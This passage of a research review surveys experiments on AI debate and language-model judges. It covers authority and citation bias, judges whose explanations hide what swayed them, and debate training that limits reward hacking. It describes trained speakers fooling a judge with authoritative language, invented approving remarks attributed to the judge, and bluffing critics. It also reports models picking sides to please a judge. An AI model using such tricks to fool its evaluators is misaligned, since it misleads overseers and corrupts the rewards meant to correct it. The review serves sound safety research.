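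Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the explanations conceal what influenced the choice. The instructions may be partly responsible. They were to explain why the response was *better*, considering correctness and clarity, and a judge could follow them without listing everything that had affected its choice. The 7-point difference is also uncertain, because it comes from only 100 pairs.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the method with six judges and more labels, though their result for the expert label again comes from GPT-4o alone. Some of the largest effects came from calling one author educated and the other uneducated. On stories, this shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points and GPT-4o's by only 8. Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned the label 13% of the time for stories and 76% of the time for factual questions. For factual questions,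 Gemma 3 27B's explanations mentioned it 58% of the time, and those of the other four judges 7% or less.

An explanation can also mention a label that had little or no effect on the judge's choice. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual questions, and Gemma in 25%, but swapping the ethnic labels changed their choices by at most 3 points. Labels for the author's gender had little effect on any of the six judges, and none of them mentioned gender.

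Anyone who audits a debate judge by reading its reasons should therefore expect to miss some influences and wrongly suspect others. The measurements of checking have the same limitation, because Claude could see only what the judges had written. If a judge favoured A because of a line describing A as a chartered accountant, its written verdict might discuss only the quotation from the annual report.

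### A professor's word and a schoolchild's

If the expert label works by suggesting competence, a higher rank should have more influence than a lower one. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. A sentence such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B" followed each question. The person had one of four ranks and endorsed either the right answer or a wrong one, without giving a reason.

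The table shows the results for a small version of the model DeepSeek-R1 on medical questions. Without an endorsement, it answered 54.3% correctly.

| Who endorsed an answer | Correct when the endorsement was right | Correct when the endorsement was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
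| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The model usually chose the answer the physician endorsed and largely ignored the students. It did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when nobody endorsed any answer. Mammen and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in 11 models, though some responded less regularly. They call it authority bias and consider it a vulnerability, because models adopted wrong answers endorsed by high-ranking people and were often more confident in those answers.

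A model can reasonably follow a physician more readily than a student, since physicians usually know more. The model had no way to detect that the physicians in this experiment were wrong half the time. Averaged over the two conditions, the physician's endorsement left the model's accuracy almost unchanged, at 55.6%. The model may have erred in switching so easily from its own correct answers.

The experiment is a poor test of models that reason before answering. The researchers took each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters and did not let it write anything first. Without an endorsement, several models performed little better than chance, including a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which got 25.7% of the medical questions right. A model that had worked out the answer first might have resisted a wrong endorsement better. The models also did not judge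 debates, where an opponent could have challenged the physician.

### Citations

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, studied citations, a cue that debaters often use. They built AuthorityBench, a collection of 220,564 prompts, by attaching real or invented citations to true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They counted how often each of seven models gave a false response.

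Citations raised every model's error rate, averaged over true and false claims. The effect was largest for true claims with invented citations. Their error rate exceeded that of true claims without citations by 22.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.6 for GPT 5.4 mini, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.2 for DeepSeek V3.2. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

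Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku seemed to distrust claims with citations attached rather than defer to them. Invented citations increased their errors on true claims and reduced their errors on false ones, by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama. Deference would have had the opposite effect, because a model that deferred to citations would accept more claims of both kinds. Three other models made more errors on both kinds of claim, and DeepSeek's errors on false claims hardly changed.

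Part of the effect may also come from the grading. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, used the researchers' correct labels to decide which responses were false, but it could not look up whether a cited source existed. Khurana and colleagues had two researchers annotate 1,500 of the responses, who agreed with each other on 90.7% of them. The general-knowledge results, which include the highest error rates, need particular caution because the "real" citations there came from other subjects and did not match the claims.

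The prestige of the cited journal and the apparent origin of the author's surname made almost no difference, whereas a physician's rank had a strong effect. The word "physician" makes a person's standing obvious, but the models may not have connected a journal's name with its standing. In the accounts dispute, a debater might therefore gain little by citing a famous accounting journal instead of an obscure one. Citing any journal might even make some judges less inclined to believe a true figure.

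### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

Besides labels describing a speaker, a judge might respond to a difference in how the speaker argues when it believes what it is saying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas.

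One study asked four language models each question five times and reworded it to see whether the answer stayed the same. It treated a stable answer as the model's belief and kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave stable answers. The models then debated each other, sometimes defending what they believed and sometimes the opposite. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged the debates.

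The debaters won more often when they defended their own beliefs. But when Carro and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare a debater's arguments for and against its own beliefs on the same question, it rated the arguments against them as better, especially in clarity and relevance.

Carro and colleagues take the wins as support for the idea behind AI debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have favoured conclusions it already accepted. Language models learn from similar text, so the judge may have shared many of the debaters' beliefs. A debater could then win by defending its own belief even if sincerity made no difference to how it argued. The experimenters told the judge to be objective, but that would not remove its opinions. Comparing debates where the judge shared the winning debater's belief with debates where it held the opposite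 belief would help to distinguish between the explanations.

The debating models behaved as if judges would favour conclusions they already agreed with. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge to the model as a person who would disagree with its belief, and asked it to choose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that would suit the judge, which in Aristotle's terms shows a lack of virtue.

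### Whether to call it trust

A person who trusts A about the closing balance believes that A is competent and honest. The experiments give some evidence that language models respond to competence, since the models followed a physician more readily than a student.

Mammen and colleagues also found traces of this inside the models. They recorded a model's internal activity while it read correct, unattributed answers written in the style of an expert or a beginner. When they subtracted the average difference between the two from the model's activity as it read a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer, its accuracy moved back towards its level without endorsements. An expert's manner and title may therefore affect a model through partly the same mechanism, even though Aristotle assigned manner to the speech and title to prior reputation. Mammen and colleagues describe their analysis of where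 in the model this happens as preliminary, and the subtraction might also have made the model less responsive to endorsements in general.

There is much less evidence on whether judges consider a speaker's honesty. None of these experiments told a judge that an expert had lied before or would profit from a wrong answer. An experiment could easily test this by adding that the physician is paid to promote a drug and measuring whether the physician's influence falls. If it stayed the same, the model would be responding to rank without considering whether the speaker was likely to tell the truth, and it would be misleading to call that response "trust".

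A judge relies on a claim if it has not checked the claim and would have given a different verdict had the speaker said something else. Researchers can measure this reliance without deciding what, if anything, the judge believes about the speaker. They can also ask whether the reliance is reasonable. By Hardwig's standard, the Qwen3.5-35B judge would have had good reason to rely on a critic that was right 89% of the time. But nobody had given it the critic's record, so it had no basis for deciding how much to rely on the critic.

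A judge that only repeats its critic also repeats the critic's mistakes, so it is no more accurate than the critic. If developers reward the critic for winning verdicts, the judge will not detect when the critic starts to mislead it.

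## What happens when debaters are trained to win

Most of the AI debaters described so far received no reward for winning. If one of them used jargon or claimed to be certain, it had either learned to do so from ordinary text or followed the experimenters' instructions. A debater trained to win is rewarded for each favourable verdict, and training makes whatever behaviour earned the reward more common.

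Suppose the judge in the accounts dispute accepts a wrong closing balance 50% of the time when A states it plainly, and 60% of the time when A adds that any accountant would agree. If A adds the phrase in one speech out of ten, the judge accepts its wrong balances 51% of the time, so the judge's weakness has little effect. Training will push A towards using the phrase in every speech, which raises the figure to 60%. Training can also uncover weaknesses that nobody knew the judge had, because it rewards anything that persuades the judge.

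Judge hacking is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system increases its reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is calculated. An opponent might prevent judge hacking by exposing the trick, but the opponent is also rewarded for winning and may learn tricks of its own.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent helps (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts provide the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

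In one condition, a lone speaker solved a problem and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In another, a critic first wrote a short critique of the solution. The critic was the same model with different instructions, and both roles learned together. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the speaker, the speaker's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained a speaker without a judge, rewarding it for matching the true answers.

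| Source of the reward | Speaker's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, lone speaker | 72.6% |
| Judge, speaker with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the lone speaker and the speaker trained on true answers, but this was a small gain of two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic raised the peak at 99.87%. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

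The two speakers differed more after their accuracy peaked. The lone speaker's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but the speaker with a critic stayed near its peak accuracy. Developers who use a judge because they lack the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so they would not know when to stop training a lone speaker.

To measure the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

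MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and FP again count the right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN the wrong and right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. Suppose a speaker solves 70 problems out of 100, and the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. The speaker's reward is 80% and the MCC is 0.49. If the speaker learns to disguise its mistakes, the judge might accept 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The reward then rises to 95% although the speaker solves no more problems, and the MCC falls to 0.15. The lone speaker's training followed this pattern. With a critic, the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer.

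Part of that stability may instead come from slower learning. To keep two-player training steady, Kenton and colleagues trained the model at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the speaker. A lone speaker that learned more slowly might also have taken longer to hack the judge.

### What the speaker and the critic learned

The lone speaker came to use authoritative language, rely on mathematical shortcuts and declare some problems flawed. It also wrote remarks approving its own solution and attributed them to the judge or an absent critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge repeated the speaker's steps and accepted claims the speaker had not justified.

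The lone speaker hacked the judge even though the judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it. The judge had also been warned that the speaker might cite results that do not exist.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in numerical order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The speaker assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch, followed by any selection of the first seven letters, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities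 for letter 9, and summing these over every selection gives 704. The judge followed the calculation and never questioned the assumption about letter 9. The calculation was valid but unsound, like A's argument about the reserves.

With a critic present, the speaker no longer showed the lone speaker's hacking behaviours, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims. This directs the judge to what has not been verified, as debate is supposed to. In one case, a speaker assumed that a sum could reach a certain minimum. The critic replied that, at that value, an equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root. The judge worked through the algebra, found the critic was right and rejected the solution.

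The critic also learned to quibble about a problem's wording, for instance by asking whether the numbers had to be real. The standard judge usually sided with the speaker when it did. When the critic invented a fault in a correct solution to a logarithm problem, the judge redid the derivation and dismissed the objection.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it earned whatever reward the speaker lost. Its disagreement therefore became less informative than disagreement from Elasky and colleagues' critics, which could win by agreeing with a correct solution.

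Training speakers to win also overrode instructions to be dishonest. Kenton and colleagues told some speakers to give convincing wrong answers. The speakers obeyed at first, but rewarding them for winning raised their accuracy back to about the usual peak.

Finding a flaw in an argument did not always settle the verdict, because the final answer could still be right. The judge might then have to solve the whole problem itself. Kenton and colleagues think debate therefore lost some of the advantage of narrowing a dispute to one small step.

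### Bluffing before a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it replied and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Critics facing this judge mainly bluffed. They invented quotations from the speaker's solution or falsely claimed that the speaker had misread the problem, and they easily persuaded the judge.

The judge could have checked these claims, unlike A's claim about the closing balance, because it had both the problem and the solution in front of it, but it had not done so. Software like the tool Khan and colleagues used could catch an invented quotation but not a false claim about what a problem means.

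When the speaker could reply to the critic, the weakened judge became more reliable, and the speaker's accuracy nearly matched the level reached with a critic and the standard judge. The replies were often accusatory and full of capital letters, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. With the standard judge, an extra reply had not helped.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

All these critics had to keep their critiques short. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and critics won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the speaker's accuracy collapsed.

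The researchers therefore limited critiques and replies to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to the original solution or the debaters' private reasoning. At 150 words, critics became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the speaker's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with present models and rules, debate training probably produces judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

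A length limit also restricts honest critics. Fifty words may be enough to point out an arithmetic mistake, but a subtle error may need a long explanation. In the accounts dispute, B might have room to say that deposits count as reserves but not to explain the accounting rule that makes them count.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate a dishonest critic because they intend to keep only the speaker's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. This is reasonable if the speaker still has a good reason to be right when the critic is dishonest. But they admit that their critics fell short of that ideal, using bold type and capitals and demanding that the judge reject the solution. They also worry that limiting the critic may hide substantive objections.

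The critic struggled partly because it had trouble persuading the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train a critic to classify solutions, it learned to tell right ones from wrong ones reasonably well, but a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too noisy, for the critic to learn from.

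### Better answers from a worse judge

In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the speaker became more accurate while critics exploited the judge with spurious objections. This can happen if the judge still favours right answers on average. For example, if a critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A right answer is then four times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so the speaker benefits from solving the problem.

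Kenton and colleagues say that the model in the experiment by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, and that the judge could already recognise most of the correct solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). In their own experiment, Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and trained all of the model's weights.

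These differences may explain why the critic improved the judge's reliability in one experiment and not in the other, but nobody has varied them one at a time. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because DeepMind's critics hacked their judge too until the researchers limited the critics' words.

### Whether the opponent has to be trained

Kenton and colleagues believe the critic has to learn alongside the speaker. In their preliminary runs, debates with an untrained critic did no better than a lone speaker. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment (2026) found a different result using *best-of-n selection*, a substitute for training that takes less compute. A model writes many answers, and the researchers favour those the judge rates highest, without changing the model.

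They collected 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. If we draw *n* times from *N* solutions, allowing repeats, and keep the best one drawn, the solution ranked *r*th from the bottom is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With *N* = 50 and *n* = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing *n* tilts the selection further towards what the judge likes, much as more training would. To simulate a skilled critic, the researchers scored each solution by how it fared against the most damaging of several critiques.

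The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a smaller model that gave one-word verdicts. When a speaker argued alone on programming problems, choosing its most convincing solutions increased the judge's approval but reduced accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. Letting the speaker reply improved accuracy on programs and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. These results come from only 28 problems.

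More damaging critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, where a critic could sometimes find an input on which the program failed. One program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. For a star with two arms of length one, its formula gave 6. In one critique, the critic also calculated 6, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The judge's estimate fell to zero after another critique, in which the critic claimed the correct figure was 4.

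The correct figure is 5, because it takes one move to reach an end, one to return, and an average of three more to reach the other end. Both the program and the critic's counterexample were wrong. The judge reached the right verdict by accepting an unverified claim that was false, and selection would reward the critic for making that claim.

Best-of-n selection also treats each problem separately, so it cannot teach a speaker a trick that works on all of them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this and suggests that a better critic may matter only once the speaker has learned to beat an ordinary one. That could explain why Kenton and colleagues found an untrained critic inadequate.

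An earlier training experiment also found that opponents helped the judge without doing much to refute each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to defend assigned answers in debates about stories that the judge could not see. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier debates. Training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants made them more convincing but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

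| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the judge. Debates gained nine points over a single consultant, and seven of those points remained when the judge heard both sides from speakers who couldn't see each other's arguments. Debates with one round, in which nobody could reply, also produced verdicts as accurate as those with two.

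Training taught the debaters to offer more evidence. They quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained one, GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have learned habits that suited the trained judge in particular.

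### Making the judge answer first

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) examined training with no opponent. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed reasoning, which Zhou used to keep accuracy low. The model also judged its own answers without seeing the correct answers, and training then favoured the ones it had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

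The wrong answers that fooled the judge after training were shorter on average than those that did so before, and neatly presented, so neither length nor emphasis explains their success. They also fooled judges not used in the training. A larger model from the same family accepted 77% of the wrong answers, up from 57% before training. Even a panel of three models from different families, all of which had to agree, accepted 55%, up from 44%.

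Zhou shows that the speaker's own accuracy limits how far a judge can overestimate it. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and *m* the share of right answers it rejects, then

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

A speaker that is right 90% of the time can seem at most 10 percentage points more accurate than it is, while one that is right 20% of the time can seem up to 80 points more accurate. The potential for deception is therefore greatest on questions the speaker finds hard.

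The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems after being told to recompute each answer and reject the speaker's when uncertain, even though it could solve 93% of such problems. Like the weakened judge at DeepMind, it had the information it needed to check the answers but did not use it. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before using the speaker's, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers.

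Having the judge answer first requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made a judge with 8 billion weights more reliable but one with 1.7 billion slightly less reliable. Developers want debate for questions the judge cannot answer alone, where writing down a wrong answer first would not help much. Zhou regards debate as a separate, complementary remedy and did not test it.

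### Human judges and questions without known answers

None of these experiments put trained debaters before human judges. Arnesen and colleagues used a language model trained on human verdicts as the judge. People might find a speech that includes the judge's approval ridiculous, and they might be persuaded by things that have no effect on a model. Kenton and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues (2025) showing that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but false answers. An opposing debater might reduce that problem, or might also learn to exploit the people judging.

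The problems also had answers that the researchers could check, so they knew that the judges were being fooled. Many of the questions developers care about lack checkable answers. A judge can redo the algebra behind an objection but cannot calculate whether a company ought to keep larger reserves. Kenton and colleagues expect it to be harder in such cases to tell plausible arguments from sound ones.

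Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such questions by training with small models. A more powerful judge, kept out of the training, would then be used in place of the true answers. If the stronger judge shares the weaker one's errors, judge hacking will look like progress. In Zhou's experiment, the larger judge accepted most of the wrong answers that had fooled the smaller one. Researchers could first try the method on mathematics and count how often the stronger judge disagrees with the true answers.
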